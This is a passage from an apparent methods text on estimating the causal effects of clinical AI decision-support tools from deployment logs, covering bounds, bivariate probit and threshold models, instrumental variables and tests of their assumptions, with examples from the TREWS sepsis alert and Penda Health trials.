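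| Simulated case | Width, Chen and Oberst | Width, Zhang and colleagues | Bounds, Zhang and colleagues | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a trial, the model gives alerts at a lower risk score | 0.704 | 0.331 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 |
| After a trial, a new risk score replaces the old one | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 |
| First model, few alerts, data only from before deployment | 0.281 | 0.140 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 |
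| First model, many alerts, data only from before deployment | 0.802 | 0.454 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 |
| Third case with some correct answers missing | 0.281 | 0.204 | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.697 |

The extra assumption roughly halves the width of the bounds in most cases, and the bounds always contain the true value. But the true values differ by at most 0.033, and the narrowest bounds are more than three times that wide. Bounds like these can rule out a disastrous update but will rarely show which of two reasonable versions is better.

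Choosing the more accurate version of a model can lead to worse outcomes. Chen and Oberst simulated one model that was correct for 62.5% of patients and another that was correct for 47.5%. Under the simulation's parameters, survival would be 48% with the first model and 71% with the second. The more accurate model alerted doctors to obvious cases they were already watching, while the other alerted them to patients whom an alert could help.

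Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial. This makes it more likely that at least one of them gave the same output as a later version, and it lets the analyst check the assumptions. If patients do worse under the more accurate model in cases where two models give the same output, the assumption about trust is false. With written advice, two versions will almost never produce identical text, so the analyst has to decide which differences matter.

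### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, show that an AI model can improve clinicians' decisions, as rated by other doctors, without measurably improving patients' health. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. A 2026 abstract with the same title describes the assignment of clinicians as random. Independent doctors who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool reported that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3%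 of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of the others (94 of 4,654). Reviewers again preferred the work of clinicians with the tool, whose odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times those of clinicians without it.

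The crude failure rate was slightly lower without AI, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups ended up with different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group. If failure rates differ between clinics, such an imbalance can reverse a small difference between the groups. The adjusted results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to 1 more.

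The ratings and the outcomes don't necessarily conflict. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If 1 in 20 of those errors (an invented figure) would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 4 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range. Most patients in primary care recover even after a mistake. Some of the improvement may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care, since reviewers judge what clinicians write down and the tool prompts them to write more.

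The trial's random assignment is a good instrument for access to the tool, but it works poorly as an instrument for following the tool's advice. Among 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. Dividing the effect of access by the share of cases in which clinicians followed the advice is valid only if access helps solely through accepted alerts. In the 2025 study, however, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, and Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid the alerts. If they are right, access also improved visits in which there was no alert to accept, and the division would wrongly attribute that benefit to accepted alerts.

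## Writing a threshold model of the joint choice

An analyst can use a threshold model instead of an instrument, but then has to write equations for how people decide. In the model, each decision depends on an unobserved score that includes hidden severity, and the person acts when the score passes a cut-off. AI tools usually involve two linked decisions, whether to use the tool and whether to act on its output, so the model needs an equation for each.

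### The equations for an alert

In the TREWS study, the system raises an alert before anyone opens it, so the output comes before use, whereas with a chatbot use comes first. Let M be the output on the alert page, A whether anyone opens the alert, T whether anyone confirms it promptly, and Y whether the patient dies.

M = g(V)

A = 1 if α₁ + β₁X + γ₁Z₁ + u₁ > 0

T = 1 if A = 1 and α₂ + β₂X + κM + γ₂Z₂ + u₂ > 0

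Y = 1 if α₃ + β₃X + δT + w > 0

Severity is missing from the first equation because nothing outside the full input, V, can change the output.

The second equation models whether a clinician opens a waiting alert. α₁ is the clinician's general readiness to open alerts, and β₁ is how much a logged variable, such as the patient's age, changes that readiness. Z₁ is an instrument for opening, perhaps the time the page takes to load, and γ₁ is the strength of its effect. u₁ represents influences on opening that are not in the log, such as a crowded ward or a patient who looks grey.

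The third equation models the clinician's decision, with the page open, about whether the patient has sepsis. The terms α₂, β₂, γ₂ and Z₂ have the same roles as before, and κ measures how much a more alarming output persuades the clinician. The term u₂ contains the clinician's trust in the system and any bedside findings that support or contradict the alert.

In the last equation, α₃ and β₃X give the patient's recorded risk of death, w contains the unrecorded causes of death, and δ is the effect of prompt confirmation. The equation omits M, so in this model an alert can affect survival only through prompt confirmation. That assumption is false if some doctors act on alerts without confirming them.

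Hidden severity enters through the three unobserved terms:

u₁ = c₁S + other causes

u₂ = c₂S + other causes

w = c₃S + other causes

c₃ is positive, because sicker patients die more often. c₁ is positive if clinicians open alerts sooner for patients who look ill. c₂ could be negative if they hesitate over frail patients with several illnesses. Because S appears in all three terms, they are correlated, and these correlations are the model's version of confounding.

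A probit model also assumes that the three terms follow a joint normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1. The joint normal shape is an assumption that could be wrong, but fixing the standard deviations is harmless because the log records only whether a score passed zero, not by how much.

A constant δ implies a larger benefit, in percentage points, for sicker patients. For example, a δ of −0.18 lowers a 2% risk of death to 1.3%, a 19.2% risk to 14.6%, and a 50% risk to 43%.

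### From hunters and fishers to the bivariate probit

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described people choosing between hunting and fishing. Each person takes the work that pays them better, so the earnings of those who fish don't show what the hunters would have earned from fishing. In the 1970s James Heckman studied a similar gap in wage data, which cover only people who have jobs. He added an equation for the decision to work and let its unobserved term correlate with the one in the wage equation. The bivariate probit applies this idea when both the choice and the outcome are yes-or-no events.

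Roy's workers choose according to what they stand to gain. *Structural Models of Selection and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls this selection on gains and notes that it makes the effect among those who choose a treatment larger than the average effect. Clinicians may likewise confirm alerts for the patients they expect treatment to help. The equations above don't allow for this because they use the same term, w, with and without confirmation. A fuller version gives each potential outcome its own term.

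Heckman's usual two-step correction doesn't work for a probit outcome. Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, recommend fitting both equations together by maximum likelihood, but warn that this causes serious numerical problems in standard software.

### Three numbers and four unknowns

The simplest version treats prompt confirmation as one choice and has no covariates or instruments:

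T = 1 if α + u > 0

Y = 1 if μ + δT + w > 0

It has four unknowns: α, μ, δ and ρ, the correlation between u and w. The TREWS counts supply three independent numbers. Clinicians promptly confirmed 61.4% of patients, 9.0% of all patients were confirmed and died, and 7.4% were unconfirmed and died. The fourth group, or the survivors in any group, follows by subtraction. Writing Φ₂ for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below given values, the model has to satisfy:

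61.4% = Φ(α)

9.0% = Φ₂(α, μ + δ; ρ)

7.4% = Φ(μ) − Φ₂(α, μ; ρ)

The first equation gives α = 0.29. For any ρ between −1 and 1, the third equation then gives exactly one μ and the second gives exactly one δ, so every correlation in that range fits the log perfectly.

| Correlation ρ | Mortality if everyone were confirmed | Mortality if nobody were confirmed | δ | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
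| Close to −1 | 47.6% | 7.4% | +1.39 | +40.2 |
| −0.3 | 20.1% | 12.7% | +0.30 | +7.4 |
| −0.11 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.6% | 19.2% | −0.18 | −4.5 |
| +0.3 | 11.3% | 29.2% | −0.67 | −17.9 |
| Close to +1 | 9.0% | 68.8% | −1.83 | −59.8 |

Confirmation reduces mortality by the raw difference if the correlation is zero, but has no effect if the correlation is −0.11, which would mean that the confirmed patients were slightly less likely to die for unrecorded reasons. A hidden factor that accounted for 11% of the variation in each of u and w would be enough to produce that correlation.

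The extremes in the table are the no-assumption bounds, so the equations and the normal distribution haven't narrowed the range of effects. Under this model, the effect remains uncertain only because ρ is unknown. Software that fits the model to such data may still print a value for ρ, but that value can only come from the starting values or the stopping rule.

Méango and Mourifié (2013) prove in *A note on the identification in two equations probit model* that the model without covariates places no restriction on ρ. In one of their simulations, the true effect was +0.3 on the probit scale, and the values that reproduced the same probabilities ranged from −0.84 to +2.19.

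### Identification by functional form

Adding covariates gives the analyst more numbers to fit. If the log records whether each patient is over 70, it supplies six independent numbers, three for each age group. If age shifts α and μ but δ and ρ are the same in both groups, the model has six unknowns. In 2000 Joachim Wilde argued on these grounds that a covariate appearing in both equations could identify the model without an instrument. G. S. Maddala had earlier held that an instrument was necessary.

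Méango and Mourifié reply that counting equations works only when the equations are linear. For example, the single equation ρ² = ¼ has one unknown and two solutions. In their example with a yes-or-no covariate, two different correlations fit all six probabilities. In another, every correlation from 0.48 to 0.60 gave a probability within 0.0001 of the one it had to match, a difference that few logs could reveal. A covariate with three values gives nine probabilities for six unknowns and still doesn't guarantee a single solution, although more variation in the covariate can help.

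Assuming that δ and ρ are the same for everyone can also produce a wrong solution. Suppose there is no hidden severity, and clinicians promptly confirm half of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones. Prompt confirmation would lower mortality from 19.2% in both groups to 14.7% among the younger patients and 14.2% among the older ones. On the probit scale, these effects are −0.18 and −0.20.

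The model can't represent that small difference as a difference in effects, so it has to change the correlation. It fits the six numbers exactly with ρ at about −0.16 and δ at about +0.07, which would mean confirmation raises mortality. A second exact fit has a more negative correlation and greater harm. A larger sample wouldn't correct either result.

The estimate is so sensitive because each group alone allows a curve of (ρ, δ) pairs, and the two curves are nearly parallel. Raising ρ by 0.1 lowers δ by about 0.16 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. The estimate is the point where the curves cross, so a slight error in the height of either curve moves it a long way.

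Ordinary significance tests may not reveal weak identification. Dufour and Wilde (2018), in *Weak identification in probit models with endogenous covariates*, found in simulations that the usual z-test rejected true hypotheses far too often when identification was weak, but the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model's fit with and without a restriction, did not. An analyst can use the same idea to check a fitted model by fixing ρ at a series of values and recording the fit and the estimated effect at each. If the fit hardly changes while the effect changes sign, the data provide little information about the effect.

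### Identification by an instrument

An instrument appears in the choice equation but not in the outcome equation. Méango and Mourifié prove that even a yes-or-no instrument is enough to identify the bivariate probit. At each value of the instrument, the pairs of ρ and μ consistent with the deaths among unexposed cases form a curve. Since the instrument can't affect baseline risk, the same pair must lie on both curves. The same curve is steeper at every point where they meet, so they can meet only once.

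In the earlier example of a hospital's AI model going down, 18% of patients died during the outage, which gives μ directly. While the model was up, staff didn't use it on 300 patients, and 20% of them died. These patients were therefore slightly sicker than average, so ρ must be about −0.06. The 100 deaths among the 700 patients on whom staff did use it then determine δ. With the probit, the AI model's average effect on all patients comes out at about −3 percentage points, whereas the instrument alone gave a range of −8 to +22.

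The narrowing comes from the probit's prediction that about 50 of the 300 patients would have died if staff had used the model, compared with the 60 who did die. The data contain no direct evidence for that figure, because staff chose not to use the model on these patients. The prediction follows from assuming a normal curve and a δ that is the same for everyone, including these 300.

*Single equation endogenous binary response models* calls the identifying power of such models fragile for this reason. If the restrictions on how people choose are wrong, an analyst who drops them and relies only on the instrument may be left with a wide range of possible effects, unless the instrument strongly predicts the exposure.

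### One choice, one ranking

A threshold model doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. Vytlacil (2002), in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models*, proved that, for a single yes-or-no choice, a threshold model with no assumed distribution is equivalent to monotonicity, which users of instrumental variables often assume already. Monotonicity requires that a change in the instrument never moves some people towards the exposure and others away from it.

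To see why, suppose an instrument has three settings, at which clinicians promptly confirm 50%, 60% and 70% of patients, and no patient loses confirmation as the setting rises. Half the patients are then confirmed at every setting, a tenth at only the second and third, another tenth at only the third, and the rest at none. We can therefore rank the patients in that order, giving each a rank, U, between 0 and 1. The clinician's choices then follow a threshold model, in which a patient is confirmed exactly when U is at most p, the share confirmed at that setting. Conversely, raising the cut-off in a threshold model can only add to the patients confirmed, so monotonicity holds.

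The ranking also makes it possible to see how the effect varies with reluctance to confirm. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, build their approach on the marginal treatment effect, the average effect among people with a given rank:

MTE(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u]

When the instrument varies continuously, this equals the slope of the outcome rate where the share exposed equals u. With three settings, the analyst gets the average effect over each of two ranges of the ranking. Suppose deaths per 1,000 patients are 180, 176 and 174 at the three settings. Moving from the first setting to the second adds 100 confirmations and prevents 4 deaths, an effect of −4 percentage points for patients ranked between 0.5 and 0.6. Moving from the second to the third prevents 2 more deaths, an effect of −2 percentage points for the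 next 100 patients.

Selection on gains would produce this pattern. Heckman (2022) explains in *MTE as Generator* that a high rank goes with a higher cost of treatment relative to its return. When the effect doesn't vary with rank, the average effect, the effect among the exposed and the effect of any policy are equal. Otherwise, each is a differently weighted average of the marginal effects. A hospital considering a move from the second setting to the third should expect 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, whatever effect confirmation has on everyone else.

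The example leaves the marginal effect unknown below 0.5 and above 0.7. In an earlier working paper, Heckman and Vytlacil show that an analyst can still bound the conventional effects, and that the width of the bounds depends on how far the instrument moves the choice. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the bounds on the average effect is 100 percentage points minus the difference between the highest and lowest shares exposed. That difference is 20 points here, so the bounds are 80 points wide. The width would be zero if the instrument moved confirmation from nobody to everybody, but that would amount to an experiment.

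The approach lets effects vary freely from patient to patient but requires everyone to respond to the instrument in the same direction. Heckman and Vytlacil describe this asymmetry as intrinsic to instrumental variables. It becomes a serious limitation when the exposure results from two decisions.

### Why one score isn't enough for two choices

One score could in principle determine both decisions. Clinicians would leave the alert unopened when their score was low, open and dismiss it when the score was moderate, and confirm it when the score was high. Anything that raised the score would make both opening and confirmation more likely.

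The evidence on TREWS doesn't fit this well. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3,035 of 3,775 sepsis patients had an evaluation within three hours. Being over 70 was the only patient characteristic significantly associated with prompt evaluation. In a separate analysis of 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis, clinicians dismissed 712. They dismissed alerts more often when patients lacked typical symptoms and when patients were more acutely ill. Recorded severity was therefore linked to dismissal but not clearly to prompt evaluation, and the same may be true of hidden severity.

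An ordered score is also restrictive because, with the usual fixed cut-offs, it assumes more than monotonicity does. Vytlacil (2006), in *Ordered Discrete-Choice Selection Models and Local Average Treatment Effect Assumptions*, shows that the ordered model is equivalent to monotonicity only if the cut-offs can vary randomly between people.

Kamat, Norris and Pecenco (2023), in *Identification in Multiple Treatment Models under Discrete Variation*, model the sequential choice with two ranks, U₁ and U₂. The clinician opens the alert if U₁ ≤ q₁ and then confirms it if U₂ ≤ q₂. The single score is the special case in which U₁ and U₂ are equal. U₂ is defined even for a patient whose alert stays unopened, because it describes how reluctant the clinician would have been to confirm the alert.

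The second score makes the counting problem worse. Without covariates, a log that separates unopened, dismissed and confirmed alerts gives five independent numbers about choices and deaths, but the probit now has seven unknowns: two cut-offs, a baseline risk, an effect and three correlations.

The joint choice can also make an instrument fail. Suppose a hospital introduces insistent reminders. Clinicians open more alerts, but they also dismiss more of those they open because the interruptions annoy them. Fifty patients gain prompt confirmation and 20 lose it. Confirmation lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for the 50 and by 40 for the 20, so the reminders prevent 5 deaths and cause 8. Dividing the 3 net extra deaths by the 30 net extra confirmations gives an estimate that confirmation raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points, although it lowers the risk for all 70 patients.

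### What Lee and Salanié prove

Lee and Salanié (2018), in *Identifying Effects of Multivalued Treatments*, show how to recover effects when several thresholds determine exposure, without assuming monotonicity or normal errors. One of their main cases is the double hurdle, where a person is exposed only after passing both thresholds. This fits prompt confirmation if an unopened alert and a dismissed one both count as no exposure.

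Their method looks for patients who are on the margin of both decisions. Raising q₁ alone adds patients whose alerts were previously unopened, and raising q₂ alone adds patients whose alerts clinicians previously dismissed. Raising both adds these two groups and also a small third group, who needed both changes. Subtracting the separate changes from the joint change isolates the third group. For very small changes, this is a cross-derivative:

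density of patients at (q₁, q₂) = ∂²P(T = 1) / ∂q₁∂q₂

effect on those patients = [∂²E(Y) / ∂q₁∂q₂] ÷ [∂²P(T = 1) / ∂q₁∂q₂]

In an invented example, each combination of thresholds applies to 10,000 patients.

| | q₂ = 60% | q₂ = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ = 70% | 4,200 confirmed, 1,700 deaths | 4,900 confirmed, 1,675 deaths |
| q₁ = 80% | 4,800 confirmed, 1,680 deaths | 5,600 confirmed, 1,651 deaths |

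Raising both thresholds adds 1,400 confirmations. Raising only one adds 600 or 700, depending on which, so 100 patients are confirmed only when both are raised. Raising both prevents 49 deaths, while the separate increases prevent 20 and 25, so 4 of the prevented deaths are among those 100 patients. The effect on their death rate is therefore −4 percentage points.

This calculation needs a separate instrument for each choice. If one variable moved both thresholds together, the analyst would see only the first and last cells of the table and couldn't isolate the group in between. Lee and Salanié therefore require one instrument that moves only the first threshold and another that moves only the second. Both must vary continuously, so that small changes are possible around any given point. To find the average effect for all patients, the instruments must also move both thresholds across their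 whole range, from nobody to everybody.

Lee and Salanié first treat the thresholds as known, then show how to recover them. Recovering them is difficult if the log records only whether the patient received the exposure, because a change in either threshold could cause a fall in confirmations. They prove that two instruments with full range are enough. When the instruments have less range, they assume that the dependence between the two ranks belongs to a particular family. The task is easier if the log records opening separately from confirmation, since q₁ can be read directly from the share of alerts opened.

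Even with a million patients in each cell of the table, the standard error of the −4 point estimate would be about 7.5 points, because the estimate depends on a tiny difference between four large groups. The TREWS study had 6,877 patients. An analyst with a log of realistic size will have to average over a wide area or assume that the effect has a smooth shape, which will then partly determine the result.

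A related result in the same paper has a gap. Some users choose among three options, such as two AI assistants and no assistant. Lee and Salanié treat this choice as three pairwise comparisons, each with its own score. Tsuda (2022), in *Identification of the Marginal Treatment Effect with Multivalued Treatments*, points out that any two of these scores determine the third, so they can't vary as freely as the theorem requires. Tsuda provides a corrected model with two scores. The problem doesn't affect the double hurdle, which Tsuda's correction uses.

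### Instruments with only a few values

Most instruments in a deployment log are discrete, such as the software version or the presence of a reminder, and the method of Kamat and colleagues gives bounds for such instruments. The analyst first fixes the correlation between the two ranks. This correlation and the observed choices determine the thresholds. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with the recorded outcomes. The analyst repeats this for every correlation considered plausible and combines the results into a final range. The analyst can also add assumptions one at a time, for example that confirmation does no harm on average at any rank, to see how much each one narrows the range.

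Kamat and colleagues applied the method to Head Start, an American preschool programme that had offered places at random because too many families applied. Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters had earlier modelled the families' choice between Head Start, other preschools and home care, using assumptions strong enough to give single values. Kline and Walters concluded that the benefit of an offer came from children who would otherwise have stayed at home, and this still held when Kamat and colleagues relaxed the assumptions. They also concluded that a small expansion of the programme would have a positive and statistically significant effect, but that conclusion generally required the original assumptions, unless test scores raise later earnings by an amount near the high end of published estimates.

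### Candidates in an AI log

A candidate has to meet the usual conditions for an instrument and also leave the other decision's threshold alone.

| Candidate | Decision it moves | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Both | Staffing and the mix of patients change with the hour |
| Number of recent alerts | Mainly use | Crowded wards may give worse care |
| Clinician's recent experience with alerts | Both | Experienced users may also treat sepsis better |
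| Habits of the clinician on duty | Either, depending on the habit | Clinicians who answer alerts may be better doctors in other ways |
| Time the page takes to load | Use | Pages load slowly when the hospital is busy |
| Random timing of a reminder | Use | A late reminder may delay treatment, or irritate the clinician |
| Random wording of the explanation | Acceptance | The wording may change treatment whatever the clinician clicks |
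| Number of clicks needed to confirm | Recorded acceptance | Treatment may stay the same |

Henry and colleagues provide evidence on the first three. Clinicians were more likely to evaluate alerts promptly on the day shift and more likely to dismiss them in the evening or overnight. Those who had recently dealt with an alert were 1.22 times as likely to evaluate a new one promptly, and were also less likely to dismiss it. Each of these variables is associated with both decisions, so neither separates them. A high number of alerts in the previous 24 hours made prompt evaluation less likely, so it affects use, but it may also indicate an overstretched ward.

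The habits of the clinician on duty are more promising where a rota assigns patients regardless of their condition. For each patient, the analyst can use the clinician's other patients to measure how often the clinician opens alerts and how often they confirm the ones they open. Both measures vary almost continuously. But a clinician who opens alerts promptly may also order antibiotics promptly without an alert, and the analyst would then attribute the effect of the clinician's skill to TREWS. Comparing the same clinicians' results from before the hospital installed TREWS could reveal this.

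Deliberate randomisation is safer. A hospital could randomise the timing of a reminder to change use, and the wording of the explanation on the opened page to change acceptance. Clinicians see the explanation only after opening the alert, so its wording can't affect the decision to open that alert. It could affect decisions to open later alerts if the same clinician always received the same wording, which is a reason to randomise by alert rather than by clinician.

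The reminder needs more care. It may prompt some clinicians to open an alert they would have ignored, but it may also make others open theirs 20 minutes sooner. If opening an alert sooner saves lives, the reminder has an effect that the yes-or-no variable A doesn't capture. The wording has a similar weakness, because a clear explanation could persuade a doctor to give antibiotics without confirming the alert.

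Changing the number of clicks avoids that weakness, but it might alter how often clinicians record a confirmation without changing how they treat patients. The analyst would then find that recording a confirmation has no effect on deaths, even though the clinical decision it was meant to represent might affect them.

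## Testing whether the threshold model can be believed

A threshold model of the joint choice depends on five assumptions: clinicians rank cases in the same order, each instrument affects the outcome only through its own decision, the instruments move those decisions far enough, the unobserved terms follow the assumed distribution, and people keep behaving as they did when the log began. An analyst can sometimes use the log to reject one of these assumptions but can't confirm all five, because the model also describes outcomes that nobody observed.

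### Two clinicians who rank cases differently

Using the clinician on duty as an instrument for acceptance requires, by Vytlacil's equivalence, that all clinicians rank cases in the same order. A clinician who accepts advice more often must therefore accept it in every case where a stricter colleague would.

Suppose that, given the same 100 cases, clinician A would accept the advice on cases 1–60 and clinician B would accept it on cases 1–40 and 61–70, perhaps because B notices a sign of illness that A overlooks. Moving the cases from B to A adds 20 acceptances, which avert 2 deaths, and drops 10 that would have averted 5. Acceptance therefore lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in the added cases and by 50 in the dropped ones. But the move increases acceptances by 10 and deaths by 3, so the instrument estimate is that acceptance raises the risk by 30 points.

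Whether the log reveals the problem depends on how ill these patients were. Suppose that 4 of the 40 patients in cases 1–40 die, as do 3 of the 30 in cases 71–100. The other 30 patients could have either of two sets of risks:

- Version 1: without acceptance, 3 patients would die in cases 41–60 and 6 in cases 61–70. With it, 1 would die in each group.
- Version 2: without acceptance, 8 would die in cases 41–60 and 5 in cases 61–70. With it, 6 and none would die.

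| | Version 1, A | Version 1, B | Version 2, A | Version 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, died | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Accepted, survived | 55 | 45 | 50 | 46 |
| Not accepted, died | 9 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Not accepted, survived | 31 | 44 | 32 | 39 |

Under a common ranking, B would reject the advice in every case where A rejects it, so A's rejected cases can't include more deaths than B's. But in version 1, A's rejected cases include 9 deaths and B's include 6. In version 2, all four comparisons are consistent with a common ranking, and the estimate is still +30 points.

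Balke and Pearl derived these comparisons, and *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) explains why they work. If the instrument is valid, each difference equals the share of patients whose exposure the instrument changes and who have a particular outcome, so no difference can be negative. Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, turned this into a formal test based on the largest apparent violation relative to its sampling error. No test of the same assumptions can extract more from the same data, but passing it is not evidence that the instrument is valid, however large the log is.

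The test also needs a lot of data to reject the threshold model. Even a simple one-sided comparison of the 9% and 6% in version 1 would need about 950 cases per clinician to detect the difference 80% of the time.

Weaker tests miss more violations. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) examines an older test of whether average outcomes change smoothly, and not too fast, as decision-makers become more lenient. If the analyst allows for large effects, that test detects none of the violations in the paper's simulations. It would also miss both versions of A and B, since 10 extra acceptances could in principle cause up to 10 deaths.

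### Looking within groups of cases

A common ranking has two other testable consequences. *Leniency Designs* (2025) points out that two equally lenient decision-makers must have the same average outcomes, because their decisions must match exactly. The more lenient decision-maker must also be at least as lenient for every kind of case. If A accepts more advice than B overall but less for patients over 70, their rankings differ.

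Słoczyński and colleagues apply the second check to 331,971 arrests in Philadelphia. They estimate the effect of pretrial detention on the length of the later prison sentence, using whether the most lenient bail judge heard the case as the instrument. The usual estimate is that detention adds 666 days to a sentence. But the judge was not more lenient than the others for every combination of offence, race, sex and period, and the tests clearly reject the instrument. A method that allows the judge to be more lenient for some groups and stricter for others gives an estimate of 130 days. Correcting for the bias from using many instruments at once reduces this to 51 to 56 days, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

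That method still assumes that, within each group, the instrument moves everyone in the same direction. Hidden severity makes this assumption doubtful for AI advice. If B overrules A's choices because of how a patient looks, and the log doesn't record appearance, the two rankings will differ among patients with identical records.

### Radiologists with different skill

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found such differences among doctors working on the same kind of case. They studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, depending on when they arrived and which staff were available. A radiologist's diagnosis rate is the share of their patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share of their patients who went home without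 that diagnosis and returned within 10 days with pneumonia.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If all radiologists ranked X-rays identically and differed only in their cut-offs, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. A patient's chance of being diagnosed is 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of a missed case is 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates still differ by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

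Diagnosis and miss rates are sometimes enough to show which of two radiologists is less skilled. Suppose each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia. The first diagnoses 120 and misses 15 cases, so 35 diagnoses are right and 85 are wrong. The second diagnoses 100 and misses 10, so 40 are right and 60 are wrong. The first finds fewer true cases and raises more false alarms, and this would hold for any number of pneumonia cases that was the same for both. Using assignment to these radiologists as an instrument would give 5 more missed cases for 20 more diagnoses, as if diagnosing pneumonia raised the risk of coming back with it by 25 percentage points. Chan and colleagues say that the standard method would lead to the same absurd conclusion in their data.

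They then fit a threshold model in which both skill and cut-off vary. Each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a cut-off. Skill, the correlation between signal and condition, averages 0.85 and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists act as if missing a case were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so those with noisier signals sensibly choose lower cut-offs. Skill accounts for 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

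The evidence against a common ranking is stronger than the estimates of skill and of the harm from a miss. It relies only on the two rates and near-random assignment, whereas the estimates also depend on the form of the model. An analyst who uses clinicians as instruments in a deployment log should expect differences in skill and check for them before fitting a model.

### Checking the exclusions

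An instrument for acceptance must not affect whether clinicians use the tool, and must affect deaths only through acceptance. Violations of the first requirement can show up directly in the log. If a hospital randomises the wording of an explanation that clinicians see only after opening an alert, the share of alerts opened should be the same for both wordings. A clear difference would mean that the randomisation failed or that clinicians had learned what to expect.

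Treatment records allow a partial check of the second requirement. Suppose 1,000 opened alerts carry a plain explanation and 1,000 carry a clearer one. With the plain wording, clinicians confirm 600 alerts and leave 400 unconfirmed, and 150 of the unconfirmed patients receive antibiotics. With the clearer wording, clinicians confirm 650 and leave 350 unconfirmed, and 190 of the unconfirmed patients receive antibiotics. If the wording were a valid instrument, the clearer version could only have moved patients out of the unconfirmed group, so the number treated without confirmation should not have risen from 150 to 190. Either the clearer wording persuaded some clinicians to treat without confirming, or it discouraged others from confirming.

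Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, separates the two kinds of failure by deriving some restrictions that involve only choices. For example, if a reminder can only make clinicians more likely to open and confirm alerts, the share of alerts confirmed can't fall. If it does fall, the assumption about choices is wrong, whether or not the reminder also affects deaths directly. The assumption may still be wrong when the choices pass this check. A accepted more advice than B in total, for instance, and only the deaths indicated that their rankings differed.

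The tests are less likely to refute an instrument when it is strong. Nobody could use the model during the invented outage, so no patients used it and died, and two of the four comparisons would hold whatever else the outage did. An outage that also delayed laboratory results could still pass all four. Słoczyński and colleagues note that all four hold automatically when everyone complies with the instrument.

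### Variation and the error distribution

From the log, the analyst can measure how far an instrument moves each decision and identify the patients it provides no direct evidence about. The analyst can also plot the combinations of opening and confirmation that the instruments produce, to check that the two don't always rise together.

The normality assumption is testable only when the data supply more numbers than the probit model has unknowns. In the outage example, the log gives four numbers: the share of patients on whom staff use the AI, deaths with and without it while it is available, and deaths during the outage. The probit model has four unknowns, so it fits these numbers exactly and leaves none to test the assumption. An instrument with three settings gives nine numbers for six unknowns, which leaves three predictions to check against the data.

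The threshold model may fit poorly because the distribution has the wrong shape, the effect varies between patients, or clinicians rank cases differently, and the fit alone can't distinguish these causes. The model can also fit well and still be wrong, because two distributions can agree where the instrument moves patients across the threshold and differ elsewhere. Refitting the model with other distributions shows how much the results depend on the choice of distribution, but only for those the analyst tries.

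### Advice that changes what people know

In the equation for confirmation, a more alarming output only raises the clinician's score. Real advice also gives the clinician information, which can change how they rank cases. In Chan and colleagues' terms, advice can change both the cut-off and the skill. The same clinician with and without the model may then differ as much as A and B do.

People also combine advice with their own judgement in ways that a single coefficient doesn't capture. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

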